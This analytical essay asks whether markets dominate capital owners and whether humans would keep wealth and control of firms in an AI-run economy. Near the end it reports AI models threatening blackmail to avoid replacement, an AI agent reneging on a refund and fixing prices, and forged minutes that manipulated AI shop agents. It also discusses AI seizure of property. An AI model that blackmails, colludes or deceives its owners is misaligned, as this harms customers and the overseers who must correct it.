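Arnold starts from the same pressure but concludes that owners do dominate, because he and Cordelli define arbitrary power differently. Cordelli counts power as arbitrary when it is used on a whim, whereas Arnold counts it as arbitrary unless something forces it to serve the people under it. But even by Cordelli's definition, a boss who sends an employee for his dry-cleaning is using power arbitrarily, since he is acting on a whim.

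Cordelli calls this kind of rule "the rule of none" and denies that it can be domination. If domination means subjection to an arbitrary will, a market cannot dominate, since it has no will. If it means subjection to any uncontrolled power, then hurricanes dominate people, which seems absurd. A republican might reply that a market, unlike a hurricane, comes from a social order that ranks some people above others. Cordelli answers that everyone is equally subject to the market, and that a price mechanism has no higher status than the people under it.

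### The trustworthy computer

Cordelli still thinks something is wrong with being ruled in this way, and she uses a thought experiment to identify it. In it, a computer makes the major decisions in your life, including whether you have children and what career you follow. It is reliable and responds to good reasons, you can see how it reaches its decisions, and you could reasonably endorse them. But you take no direct part in making them.

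Cordelli expects most people to find this objectionable even though the computer decides well. She argues that the person can no longer understand their life as their own work, or affirm it as an expression of priorities they have set and could revise. She calls this condition alienation. People in it typically feel powerless and detached, whereas someone who depends on a master feels the need to please him.

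Cordelli then applies the idea to a whole society. Investment largely determines which industries grow, what jobs exist and whether green energy replaces oil. Private investors make these decisions separately and for profit, so citizens cannot see the resulting society as something they made together. She also thinks that uncoordinated investment is wasteful and irrational, which gives citizens less reason to affirm the society it produces. The computer's decisions are not wasteful or irrational, and she uses it to show that better decisions alone would not remove the alienation.

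The example depends on whether the person can switch the computer off, which Cordelli does not specify. If she can but chooses not to, she has delegated her decisions and arguably remains their author, like a patient who lets a trusted doctor choose her treatment. If she cannot, a republican will say that the computer resembles a kind master, whose good decisions do not make the slave free. Cordelli could reply that a computer has no will and so cannot be a master. But that reply assumes that domination requires a will, so the example alone cannot show that the wrong is alienation rather than domination.

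### Whether many wills can dominate

Domination does not seem to need a single will. Vrousalis describes a prison with 990 inmates and 10 guards, in which inmates become guards by squeezing through a few loopholes. Each guard keeps order and watches the loopholes for his own benefit. The guards never plan together, and one may even expect the others to shirk, yet together they keep the inmates in their power. So even if Cordelli is right that investors are not a collective agent, they could still dominate people. Cicerchia takes a middle position in *Structural domination in the labor market* (2022), accepting that societies can produce domination unintentionally but holding that agents must be involved in it.

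Arnold points out that separate employers have this kind of power over a worker because she has to accept whatever terms they all demand. The same reasoning applies to an owner who needs outside finance, because any lender can insist on the going rate of return when the others would do the same. If separate employers can dominate a worker, it is hard to see why separate lenders could never dominate an owner.

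The owner is still in a much better position than the worker. Capitalists, as Arnold defines them, own enough to live well without selling their labour power, so an owner who finds the lenders' terms intolerable can usually sell up. She may also have no one to obey or, as a slave does, to flatter. When thousands of small shareholders sell, or customers go elsewhere, her company suffers, but none of them could have made her do anything. If the company relies on one bank or one large customer, she may be dominated, though by that bank or customer rather than by the market.

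The people who uphold the market's rules might also supply the missing will. Gourevitch thinks owners do this, because anyone who uses productive property thereby intends to defend private ownership. Cordelli replies that a person can intend something without intending everything it presupposes. A pensioner has to put her savings somewhere, but she need not intend the property system's effects on workers. But if Gourevitch is right, the will behind the market is partly the owner's, which makes it harder to describe him as its victim.

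The state is a better candidate for the dominator because it is an agent and can change the rules, as it did when the Factory Acts limited working hours for whole trades. Cordelli considers three possibilities. If the state merely serves capital, it has no independent will with which to dominate anyone. If it is partly independent, it may still lack the power to replace private investment. If it is fully independent, it could dominate its citizens by keeping the present system when it could end it, but then the dominator would be the state, not capitalism.

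Arnold argues that governments give up policies that owners dislike for fear that owners will move their money elsewhere. If so, this fear forces the state to track owners' interests, and by his own definition the state does not dominate them as a class. It might still dominate an owner whose interests differ from those of the rest, such as one who wants a shorter working day for everybody.

On balance, Cordelli seems right that competition alone does not dominate owners in the republican sense, mainly because nobody in the market can give an owner orders. Investors' lack of a common plan is a less important reason. An AI system with aims of its own might be able to give owners orders.

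### What the owner has lost

If Roberts is right, the mill owner who cannot introduce a ten-hour day is dominated, because his business depends on choices that other people need not justify to him. This is true even if he grows rich and never comes close to ruin. His workers are dominated in the same way, and they also have to obey him.

On Vrousalis's and Arnold's accounts, competition takes away only some of the mill owner's options. That is a real loss if he most wanted to run the mill on a ten-hour day, but he keeps his power over his workers.

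According to Cordelli, the mill owner has lost joint authorship of his society. He loses it as a citizen, as his workers do, and neither high profits nor wise investment managers would restore it. Her remedy includes a central planning agency for investment, public banks and self-managed firms whose boards include randomly chosen stakeholders. Under it, he would gain a say in his society's future but lose most of his private control over the mill.

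## Whether human owners would keep their share of wealth

Marx expected the surviving owners' share of wealth to grow, but he had to consider only human owners. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether human owners would keep their share if AI systems ran the economy. They mostly use "capital" in the economists' sense, but sometimes they mean the money that buys productive assets.

### The case that owners win

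L Rudolf L (2024), in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, argues that AGI (artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI that can replace human labour) would give a permanent advantage to whoever held significant capital at the start. Rich people currently have trouble turning money into results. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin in 2000 with billions of dollars, yet SpaceX, which started two years later and had less money for most of its history, has far outdone it. L Rudolf L attributes this to the best people being rare, hard for an investor to recognise and often unwilling to be bought. AGI would remove these obstacles, because anyone who could pay for the chips could run copies of the best AI engineer. Money would then buy results more easily than ever, and people with talent but no money would lose their usual way of getting ahead.

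Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think Thomas Piketty was wrong about the past. Piketty claimed that wealth concentrates over the generations unless wars, taxes or spendthrift heirs interrupt the process, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. But a worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so when the rich accumulate capital, each new unit earns less and wages rise. This is why capital's share of income in developed countries has historically stayed between about 20 and 40 per cent.

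Full automation would break this mechanism. Trammell and Patel define full automation as a state in which capital is abundant and machines could produce every good and service, or a close substitute. Robots would not need workers to operate them, so they would stay useful as they multiplied, and the share of income paid to their owners would rise towards 100 per cent.

Incomes would then become at least as unequal as wealth. Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. If everyone owned the same mixture of assets, the figure for income would rise to about 0.75. But real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and a cheap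 house in Kansas City isn't used to make chips or robots. Trammell and Patel suggest that the figure for income might settle at 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

In practice the rich would probably increase their share of wealth, since they save more and can buy into firms that are closed to small investors. The largest fortunes would eventually belong to those who started richest, saved most, took enough risk to grow fast without going bankrupt, and restricted their heirs' ability to squander the money. Many people who own assets today would therefore fall behind. For example, a family that owns only its home would see its share of total wealth shrink much as a worker's would.

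Trammell and Patel recommend a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries, to prevent some humans from owning too much. They assume that the owners, however few, are human.

### New assets that old owners do not hold

Beren Millidge, whose essay Kulveit and colleagues cite, expects human owners to grow richer while their share of the economy shrinks towards zero. He gives five reasons for this. The last, that managers know more than investors, concerns control more than wealth.

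His first reason is that an economic revolution changes what counts as capital. Before industrialisation, capital mostly meant farmland, whose yield was well known and varied little. Factories, canals and railways were riskier but could return far more, and the people who built them became richer than the landowners despite starting with much less. Millidge thinks AI could also create new kinds of asset, including computing power and AI systems themselves, and that the people who own most of today's assets would not necessarily own most of the new ones. Their existing wealth may even be a hindrance, because moving a fortune out of the old assets is costly and the new ones are hard to understand.

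Millidge doubts that an owner could protect herself by buying a little of everything. An index fund mostly holds companies that are already large and listed, while in an upheaval most of the growth goes to new ones. No fund lets a saver buy a share in every start-up in Silicon Valley. The closest option might be a pension fund that invests in venture capital through a chain of intermediaries who each take a cut. Some new firms also need very little outside money. Many early industrialists borrowed enough for one factory or mine and built the rest from its profits, which left investors with little to buy.

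The evidence in *Capital in the 22nd Century* supports Millidge on this point. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent now, so an investor who buys only listed shares misses more than she used to. But Trammell and Patel draw a different conclusion, that large private investors will outperform small ones.

Tom Davidson doubts that all humans would lose out. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he suggests that owners could have AI systems invest for them, as venture capitalists do now. One commenter objected that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way at the time to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advisers were. Another replied that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as they restrict people, which is hard to rebut. If a pension saver misses the growth of an AI company, the gains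 go to its founders, early employees and private backers, who are also human. Millidge's first two reasons would explain a shift of wealth from humans to AI systems only if AI systems can own some of the new assets.

### How value leaks to newcomers

In the third reason, Millidge explains how an AI system that started with nothing could acquire wealth in an economy that humans wholly owned. To keep all the gains from growth, human owners would have to charge each user of their capital exactly what it was worth to that user. Economists call this perfect price discrimination. Any value the owners don't charge for stays with the user, which Millidge calls value leakage.

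Suppose a landowner has three identical sites, worth £100, £200 and £300 a year to three manufacturers. If she knew these figures, she could charge each manufacturer the full amount and collect £600. If she has to set a single rent, she earns the most by charging £200. Two of the manufacturers pay it, so she collects £400. The one who would have paid £300 keeps £100 a year, and may in time use it to buy land of his own.

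According to Millidge, feudal landlords came close to charging the full amount because everyone knew what a field would yield and tenants farmed in much the same way. Landlords could not do the same to an industrialist, who knew far better than they did what a factory on the site would earn. Human investors would be at a similar disadvantage if they supplied computing power to businesses that AI systems had designed and ran.

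Some leakage happens in any growing economy, and new fortunes arise from it. Trammell and Patel agree that the biggest new fortunes don't currently go entirely to the biggest old investors, because founders keep some of the gains. They expect this to end when the entrepreneurs are "pieces of capital, owned and passed down". Even if an AI entrepreneur outwits the investor who finances it, its profits go to whoever owns it. A researcher who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* disagreed in a comment on their essay, citing Millidge, and predicted that the human share of capital would by default fall to roughly zero.

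They disagree mainly about whether an AI system keeps what it makes. Millidge says he is describing a world of independent AI agents that replicate, trade and support themselves. He thinks firms have little direct economic incentive to build such agents instead of obedient ones, but he expects some to appear eventually through mistakes, through malice or because firms gradually give their systems more autonomy. His argument about leakage is persuasive for a world of independent agents, but it gives an owner of obedient systems little reason to worry.

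### The arithmetic of dilution

The fourth reason is that even small losses compound. Suppose human owners begin with everything and permanently lose a fraction *L* of their remaining share to newcomers in each round of growth. After *n* rounds they hold (1 − *L*)ⁿ of the total. Their share halves in about 69 rounds if *L* is 1 per cent, and falls to 12.5 per cent after three rounds if *L* is 50 per cent. Millidge thinks newcomers probably took more than half of the new value during the Industrial Revolution and still do.

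The outcome then depends on how long a round lasts. Millidge calls a round an economic generation and says that it gets shorter as growth speeds up. The human share can be calculated more exactly if we assume that newcomers take a fraction *L* only of newly created wealth, that owners keep what they already have, and that everyone earns the same return and reinvests it. When total wealth has grown by a factor *W*, the human share is *W* to the power of −*L*. If *L* is 1 per cent, humans would still own half of all wealth after it had doubled a hundred times. That would take more than two thousand years at a growth rate of 3 per cent a year, but only a century if wealth doubled every year. If *L* is 50 per cent, the human share would fall to half after two doublings.

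Faster growth therefore makes human owners' share of wealth shrink sooner, but not by more per doubling. An owner who would have left a comfortable share to her great-grandchildren might see it diluted in her own lifetime, though her fortune would still grow. At a leak of 50 per cent, human owners have half the total after two doublings, but the total is four times as large, so they are twice as rich as when they started.

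In Millidge's formula, no wealth flows back to humans. A simple extension adds a return flow *r*, the fraction of the newcomers' share that humans recover each round through taxes or rents. The human share then stops falling at *r* / (*r* + *L*), where the amount leaking out equals the amount coming back. If the leak *L* is 1 per cent and *r* is 4 per cent, the human share settles at 80 per cent.

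| Human share in the long run | No return flow | Return flow of 1% | Return flow of 4% | Return flow of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of 1% | 0% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Leak of 10% | 0% | 9% | 29% | 67% |
| Leak of 50% | 0% | 2% | 7% | 29% |

Any leak, however small, eventually takes everything if the return flow is exactly zero, but not otherwise. Just to keep half, though, humans need a return flow as large as the leak, which would have to be large if Millidge is right about the leak's size.

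The form of the return flow also affects which humans receive it. A tax on AI systems' wealth would go to the state and perhaps to citizens in general, so it could maintain the human share without helping the old owners. Rent would go only to owners of things the AI systems needed. Trammell and Patel estimate that land and other natural resources earn around 5 per cent of world income. They see few signs of a rise, but expect the share to approach 100 per cent eventually if solar panels and robot factories fill the available land.

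### What AI systems could earn and keep

Davidson gives three replies to the claim that humans would lose their economic position, each about a different term in this arithmetic. The first is that AI systems may earn nothing. If they have no wages or property, all income comes from capital and goes to the humans who own it, so the leak is zero. Davidson also doubts that competition would change this, because an owner can stay competitive by letting her AI systems make as much money as possible without supervision and collecting the proceeds. This reply holds as long as the law and the AI systems themselves treat whatever a system makes as belonging to its owner.

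His second reply is that even AI systems that earned wages might be unable to save. People can make more chips and run more copies, so competition between copies would push their earnings down to the cost of the computing power they run on. A critic in the comments answered that the same reasoning would mean companies can never grow, since competition pushes their revenue down towards their costs. Yet some companies earn more than they spend and build up lasting advantages, and some AI systems might do so too.

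*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) gives the subsistence argument some support. In its model, output needs both physical machines and the thinking that directs them. Once AI can do all the essential thinking, it can be copied onto any available hardware, so hardware becomes the scarce input. The share of income going to AI software may rise sharply for a time but then falls towards zero. The share going to human work also falls towards zero, and the owners of chips and robots receive almost everything. If those owners are human, the wages of AI systems come back to them as payment for computing power.

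Humans would then be safe only while they kept the hardware, and Trammell and Patel's reasoning suggests that they might not keep it. They predict that the world will go to whoever saves most and can best commit to saving, and they remark that AI agents may find commitment much easier than people do. Suppose AI systems somehow came to hold a thousandth of all capital, that all capital returned 10 per cent a year, and that human owners spent a fifth of their return while the AI systems spent nothing. The AI systems would hold half of all capital after about 375 years. The human owners' share would shrink because they spent part of their return, even if no more of their wealth passed to the AI systems.

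Davidson's third reply is that governments could tax AI systems' earnings at more than 50 per cent and give the money to humans. The formula for the return flow also works when both fractions apply only to new wealth. A 50 per cent tax would then keep the human share at 98 per cent if 1 per cent of new wealth leaked, and at 50 per cent if 50 per cent leaked. This would be strong protection if governments could collect the tax.

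Trammell and Patel argue that taxing capital would be hard. Robot factories need no local workforce, so their owners can put them in whichever country taxes them least, and fast growth lets capital shift there sooner. If an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and one raises its tax, she can put all her new investment in the other. She would then have twice as much capital in the low-tax country after around a decade at an interest rate of 5 per cent, or after a year at 100 per cent. An AI system with its own wealth could presumably shift its capital in the same way.

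The payments would also have to last. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, note that every developed country already supports large groups whose labour is not considered very valuable, especially the elderly, and that no law of nature prevents this from continuing indefinitely. But the people who pay for this support today mostly have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. Trammell and Ho compare ways of making the payments more secure. A basic income depends on the state's willingness to keep paying it, while a grant of shares gives people dividends and votes wherever the company moves. Their most extreme option would also give each citizen a switch that could shut down some of the machines.

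### What happened to the landed aristocracy

Millidge cites the European aristocracy as historical evidence that wealth alone does not secure its owners' future. When industrialisation began, aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled most governments, and factories and railways needed a great deal of investment. Yet the aristocrats did not end up owning the new industries, and within one or two centuries they were a minor force. In some countries this happened without any violence.

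The evidence supports him on landowners' share of wealth. Piketty estimates that farmland made up more than half of all wealth in Britain and France around 1700 and makes up at most about 2 per cent today. But the change was slow. The historian W. D. Rubinstein found that landowners made up more than half of the very richest people in Britain until about 1880, a century after the first cotton mills.

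The usual objection is that many aristocrats' descendants are still rich. Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins followed rare surnames in English and Welsh probate records from 1858 to 2012 and found that a family's wealth was still correlated with its wealth five generations earlier, though not all the families were landed. Some old landowners did very well, such as the dukes of Westminster, who owned fields on the edge of London that became Mayfair and Belgravia.

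Such families are easy to notice because they stayed rich. Eighteenth-century Europe had perhaps three or four million nobles, around 2 per cent of the population, and nobody keeps count of the descendants who now live on a salary. Revolutions in France and Russia confiscated much of the nobles' land. The heirs who did stay rich kept their income, but their class lost most of its share of the total. They are not really a counterexample, since Millidge expects human owners to grow richer too.

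That loss had causes besides leakage. In Britain, cheap grain from abroad brought rents down after the 1870s, and the top rate of death duty rose from 8 per cent in 1894 to 40 per cent in 1919 and 80 per cent in 1949. Voters who did not own estates did much to bring about those taxes. Landowners also did not resist as a group. A landlord who leased ground to a railway or opened a mine made money from it, even if railways and mines helped to end the dominance of landlords in general. Owners of AI systems might likewise profit from each concession to their systems.

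The analogy is weakest in one respect, which is that industrialists worked for themselves. If every lord had owned engineers and mill managers in proportion to his land, devoted to making him richer, the aristocracy would have had about the same share of the factories as of the fields. Owners of aligned AI systems would be in roughly that position, but if the systems worked for themselves, their owners would be in the position of the actual aristocracy.

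### Whether property law would hold

All these calculations assume that courts will still enforce owners' claims, which Ben Thompson doubts. In *AI and the Human Condition*, his January 2026 reply to Trammell and Patel on Stratechery, he finds it odd that AI systems able to do everything would still be under human control and subject to 2025 property laws. He thinks it more realistic that humans would lose control of them. If abundance did arrive peacefully, he expects that people's understanding of property would change considerably.

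Thompson also asks whether it would matter who owned the robots if everyone could have whatever they wanted. It might not matter to an owner who cares only about her income, but she would still have lost her share and would depend on whoever owned the robots to keep supplying her.

In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an Astral Codex Ten reply to L Rudolf L, Scott Alexander considers gentler ways that owners might lose their fortunes. He suggests that very capable and benevolent AI systems might level out human inequalities unprompted, but he is not optimistic, because AI companies and governments would each rather have systems that obey them. He thinks it quite likely that elected governments would tax large fortunes until they converged with everyone else's. In that case owners would lose to other humans, much as British landlords did.

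Growiec and colleagues describe two outcomes in which AI systems take the wealth. In one, the systems respect human property and both they and humans build up capital, but the human share of the economy still shrinks towards zero. Growiec and colleagues treat independent AI systems like foreign investors, because it makes no difference to a country's people which of the two takes the profits.

That result depends on the two economies staying separate. In this scenario, human-owned machines fall behind because they work with human minds, perhaps assisted by AI tools. If a human could lease her data centre to the AI economy, she would earn what the AI systems were willing to pay for it, and her share of wealth need not vanish. The result holds only if something keeps her out of the faster economy, or if she spends a larger fraction of her return than the AI systems spend of theirs.

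In the other outcome, capable AI systems disregard human property rights and take all the physical capital, perhaps after a conflict over energy, land or minerals. The systems would then set human incomes, "potentially at zero". Growiec and colleagues discuss taxes and transfers on the assumption that humanity avoids this outcome. That is reasonable in a survey of redistributive policy, but owners cannot rely on their work for reassurance that AI systems would respect their property.

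AI systems that traded with one another might have their own reason to uphold property law, since habitual confiscation could threaten all their titles. But people have often strictly respected property among themselves while readily taking it from outsiders. European settlers in North America and Australia registered, sold and inherited land under a careful legal system while they dispossessed the people who already lived on it. Human owners would be safe only if AI systems treated them as members of the property system, and the owners would no longer have labour to offer in return.

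In the exchange under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a defender of the disempowerment argument said that owners would depend on the state more than they do now. Davidson asked why, since property already depends completely on the state. The defender answered that someone who loses her savings today can still earn a wage, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. In a fully automated economy, every owner, including the richest, would be in the pensioner's position.

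## Whether owners would control what they own

Index-fund holders already own shares in companies they do not control. Marx noticed in the 1860s that owners were hiring managers to run their businesses, and around 1930 American researchers measured how far this had gone. AI could take the process further, because it might replace all the human managers.

### Marx on lenders and managers

Marx's mill owner provides the money and runs the mill. In *Capital Vol. III Part V*, Marx divides these roles between a money-capitalist, who lends money and stays out of production, and a functioning capitalist, who borrows it and runs the business. Suppose a manufacturer borrows £1,000 at 5 per cent and makes a profit of £150. He pays the lender £50 in interest and keeps £100, which Marx calls profit of enterprise. Marx says that even a manufacturer who uses his own money comes to see his profit in these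 two parts, as if he had lent the money to himself.

Owners can hire managers. Marx writes that "an orchestra conductor need not own the instruments of his orchestra." He points to England's cooperative factories, where the workers paid the manager and profits were above average, as proof that production no longer needed the capitalist. He adds that after every crisis, some ruined manufacturers went back to manage their old factories for low wages, often under the creditors who had taken over the factories.

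In Marx's account, the joint-stock company, which raises its capital from many shareholders, completes the separation between owning capital and managing it. The capitalist who runs the business becomes "a mere manager" of other people's capital, and the owner becomes "a mere money-capitalist". Marx expected common ownership to follow, since the owners no longer took part in production. He also saw that managers could cheat the owners. He wrote that in some companies layers of directors used supervision as a pretext to "plunder the stockholders", and that their fees tended to be highest where they supervised least.

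The economist J. W. Mason describes Marx's two capitalists as two human bodies that the same capital occupies in turn. He also stresses that Marx's managers both coordinate production and make reluctant workers work harder. In a fully automated company, only the coordination would remain, and nothing in Marx's account requires a human to do it.

### The shareholders of the Pennsylvania Railroad

*The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), by the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means, made the separation of ownership and control famous. Means had already published the main figures in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (1931). He studied who had the power to choose the board of directors at each of the 200 largest American companies outside finance, which together held nearly half of the corporate wealth in those sectors.

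At the end of 1929, the largest shareholder in the Pennsylvania Railroad owned about a third of 1 per cent of its stock, and the twenty largest together owned 2.7 per cent. No director held a tenth of 1 per cent. An ordinary shareholder could ignore the annual election or sign his vote over to a committee picked by the managers, so the managers could choose their own successors. The closest parallel Gardiner Means could find was the Catholic Church, where the pope appoints the cardinals and the cardinals elect the next pope.

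Means concluded that managers controlled 44 per cent of the companies and 58 per cent of the group's wealth. In another 21 per cent of the companies, someone with a small stake kept control through a legal device. The Van Sweringen brothers, for example, ran eight railroads worth over $2 billion with an investment of less than $20 million, through a chain of holding companies in which each controlled the next. A person or small group owned half the stock or more in only 11 per cent of the companies. Means had reliable information on nearly two thirds of the companies and relied on press reports and guesswork for the rest.

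Means thought that shareholders mostly just approved what managers decided. They did sometimes revolt, as in 1929, when shareholders of the Childs restaurant chain expelled its managers, who had allegedly tried to turn customers into vegetarians. Means compared shareholders with factory workers, because he thought the corporation was taking control away from the people who supplied the money, as the factory had taken it away from the people who did the work.

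Ownership and control did not separate everywhere. *Corporate Ownership Around the World* (1999) examined large companies in 27 wealthy economies and found that relatively few had widely scattered shareholders, except where the law protected shareholders very well. Families or the state controlled most of the others. *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?* (Cheffins and Bank, 2009) reviewed the historical research on the United States and concluded that the separation was still an appropriate starting point there, though the pattern varied between companies.

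These findings suggest that shareholders give up control most readily where the law makes it safe. If so, owners might hand decisions to AI systems fastest in the countries where they feel most secure.

### Managers as a new ruling class

James Burnham, an American philosopher who had recently left the Trotskyist movement, argued in *The Managerial Revolution* (1941) that managers were replacing capitalists as the ruling class. He thought ownership meant very little without control, and that the real owners were whoever controlled access to the means of production and had first claim on the product. He expected managers to take over, mainly through state ownership, because modern industry could not run without their technical knowledge. He thought the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany had gone furthest in this direction.

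João Bernardo gives a Marxist version of this view in an essay published by ZNetwork. He treats managers as a second capitalist class alongside the bourgeoisie. Managers hold capital collectively by controlling it, and they pass it on by choosing who joins them rather than by leaving property to their children.

In the United States and western Europe, shareholders kept their property and dividends after Burnham published his theory in 1941, although they knew no more about engineering than before. Managers had indispensable knowledge, but shareholders still had the legal power to replace them. Such knowledge alone may therefore not be enough to make a ruling class of AI systems that ran the economy. Burnham's theory is more worrying for owners if they can no longer use their legal power to replace whoever runs the economy.

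### One class of investors and managers

Many social scientists took Berle and Means to have shown that capitalists no longer ran the economy. The sociologist Maurice Zeitlin disputed this in 1974, arguing that capitalists might still be deeply involved in corporate decisions despite the formal separation of ownership from control. He said researchers had to examine the connections between families, banks and companies before concluding that the capitalist class had disappeared.

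In *The 'Corporate Governance' Myth*, the legal scholar Stephen Diamond rejects the idea that ownership is separate from control. He argues that large investors, directors and senior executives belong to a single class that both owns and controls. Executives usually hold shares and take their pay out of profits, so they want the same thing as the investors. They may quarrel over the proceeds, but they do so as members of the same class, like the capitalists Marx described as "hostile brothers" dividing their loot.

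Diamond's best example of investors' power over managers is General Motors. In the late 1980s, its managers rebuffed two pension fund representatives who complained about the company's failing strategy. The chief executive retired soon afterwards, and pressure from the same funds forced out his successor within a year and a half. Other scholars cite the rebuff as a case of managers ignoring owners. Diamond thinks big investors can force out executives but seldom need to.

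The case shows that investors can remove managers who lose money. Diamond's other cases suggest that investors can't easily demand anything other than profit. The founders of the classified-advertising site craigslist held most of its shares and wanted to protect its community spirit from eBay, a minority shareholder, but a Delaware court ruled that directors of a for-profit company could not adopt a policy that did not aim to increase its value for shareholders. The handicrafts site Etsy went public in 2015 with a formal commitment to social responsibility. It dropped the commitment and dismissed its chief executive two years later, when it ran into financial trouble.

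Owners who want only profit may therefore have all the control they care about. But in practice, owners have much less control over anything else than Diamond's account of a ruling class suggests. A profitable company could hand every decision to AI systems without giving its investors any reason to use their power to intervene.

Diamond's argument also relies on managers having a financial stake in the company. An AI manager would own no shares and draw no salary, so it would not belong to the class he describes. It would serve that class only if its developers had successfully trained it to.

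### Founders who keep the votes

Some owners have kept control of their companies by holding shares with extra votes. If a founder owns 14 of a company's 100 shares, and each of his carries ten votes while the others carry one, he casts 140 of the 226 votes, or 62 per cent. Mark Zuckerberg's position at Meta is close to this. Diamond notes that Google's founders made a similar arrangement, and that in 2017 a social media company went public with shares that had no votes.

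The idea that owners might not control what they own predates AI. In 1925 the bank Dillon, Read controlled the carmaker Dodge Brothers, a $130 million business, through voting stock representing an investment of less than $2.25 million. According to Means, non-voting common stock was so unpopular that the New York Stock Exchange stopped listing new issues of it.

A founder with most of the votes can replace a manager, human or AI, without persuading anyone, so he is the kind of owner most likely to keep control after automation. But his majority leaves the other owners without control, since they can never outvote him. If founders were the only owners who still had a say, the result would be power concentration, and most shareholders would be among those without power. A founder's extra votes would also be of little use if he could no longer understand what his company was doing.

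### What managers know and shareholders do not

When an owner hires someone to act for her, economists call her the principal and the person she hires the agent. A principal-agent problem arises when the agent's interests differ from the principal's and she cannot fully observe what he does. For example, a manager might buy a rival company because he would enjoy running a bigger one, but tell the shareholders that the purchase will save money. They may not find out for years whether it did.

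Small shareholders also have little reason to check. Suppose a £10,000 investigation would reveal waste, and removing that waste would add £500,000 to the company's value. A shareholder with 1 per cent of the stock would gain £5,000, so she would lose money if she paid for the investigation alone. All the shareholders would benefit if they shared the cost, but each would prefer the others to pay.

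Beren Millidge's fifth reason for doubting that capital will keep humans in charge builds on this problem. He argues that managers already have more legal and practical control than investors because they concentrate on one company while investors spread their attention over many. Companies also run partly on personal relationships that outsiders cannot see. Investors can usually prevent the worst abuses but do little more. Millidge expects AI managers to widen the gap. They would probably be more intelligent than their human overseers, process more information and act faster. They could also coordinate better with one another, and their businesses would be in new industries that human investors barely understood. So humans might lose practical power well before they lost their share of the wealth.

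Millidge shows convincingly that AI managers would know more than shareholders, but a principal-agent problem also requires a difference in interests. A patient may understand almost nothing of what her surgeon does and still get the operation she asked for. If an AI manager were aligned with the shareholders, its greater knowledge and speed would benefit them. They would also keep control in one sense, because the manager would act differently if they wanted something different.

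But shareholders might not be able to tell whether they had such a manager. Their dividends would look the same if the AI system had its own aims and found it useful to pay them for the time being. And if the system faithfully obeyed the chief executive rather than the shareholders, they would find the chief executive harder to supervise.

### Which checks would work on an AI manager

Companies pay human managers partly in shares to discourage them from pursuing their own interests. This would not work on an AI system that had no use for money. A system that wanted money for its own purposes could be paid this way, but it would then accumulate wealth that humans used to own. For most AI managers, training takes the place of pay, and developers use it to reward the behaviour they want. Shareholders don't do the training, so they would have to trust whoever did.

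An AI manager looks easier to dismiss than a human one, because it has no contract to pay off and a board could switch to a competitor's system in much less time than the General Motors investors needed. That would be a strong check if the board noticed something wrong and had a better replacement. If every available system had similar faults, or if no human in the company still knew how it worked, the board might decide that keeping a bad manager was safer than interrupting the business.

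An AI manager might also resist being replaced. In an experiment that Anthropic published in June 2025, researchers gave each AI model access to a fictional company's email, which revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of runs, and models from several other companies did so in most runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so these figures do not predict how often this would happen in a real company. They do show that owners cannot assume an AI manager would cooperate with its own replacement.

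Takeovers discipline managers because a badly run company has a low share price, so a buyer can acquire it cheaply, replace the managers and profit from the improvement. Buyers with good AI systems of their own might find such companies sooner than they do now. But this check, too, works only when returns are poor, and a buyer cannot force a takeover of a company whose founder holds most of the votes.

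Courts can make directors pay for disloyalty, but an AI system has no money to lose and cannot go to prison. Delaware law still requires every director to be a natural person, so shareholders would have someone to sue, which gives directors a reason to supervise the systems they rely on. A director who could not follow a system's reasoning might document that he had asked it the right questions. That record would help him in court without giving shareholders any more control.

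### AI agents in charge of a shop

Researchers have begun letting AI agents run small businesses. In Project Vend, which Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs described in June 2025, a version of Claude ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves.

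Claudius lost money. It turned down $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and gave a discount to almost anyone who argued for one. It once told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

In a second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, Claudius had a newer model and better tools, and it mostly stopped having loss-making weeks. Anthropic also gave it an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to impose financial discipline. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Seymour approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on Claude, which may explain why Seymour did little to restrain Claudius.

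Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* tested a similar machine in their newsroom that winter. One of them forged minutes in which the company's board suspended the AI chief executive's authority and stopped all sales for profit. The AI agents accepted the minutes and made everything free, and the business ended up more than $1,000 in debt. The owners did lose control, but to customers who impersonated them, and the agents had no plan of their own.

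More capable agents have failed in a different way. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported on a simulated vending business run by Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance after a year. It turned $500 into about $8,000 on average, a record at the time. It also promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send it, and in a version with competing machines it arranged with the rival agents to fix prices. The model may have identified the customers as simulated. Still, an owner who checked only the bank balance would have been pleased with the result and unaware of the price-fixing, for which a real owner could be prosecuted.

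AI models have done less well in tests of investment decisions. In late 2025 the research company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for just over two weeks. Two made a profit, and the other four lost about 30 to 63 per cent. The contest was too short and the market too volatile to reveal much about the models' skill. Nof1 could also end the contest at any time.

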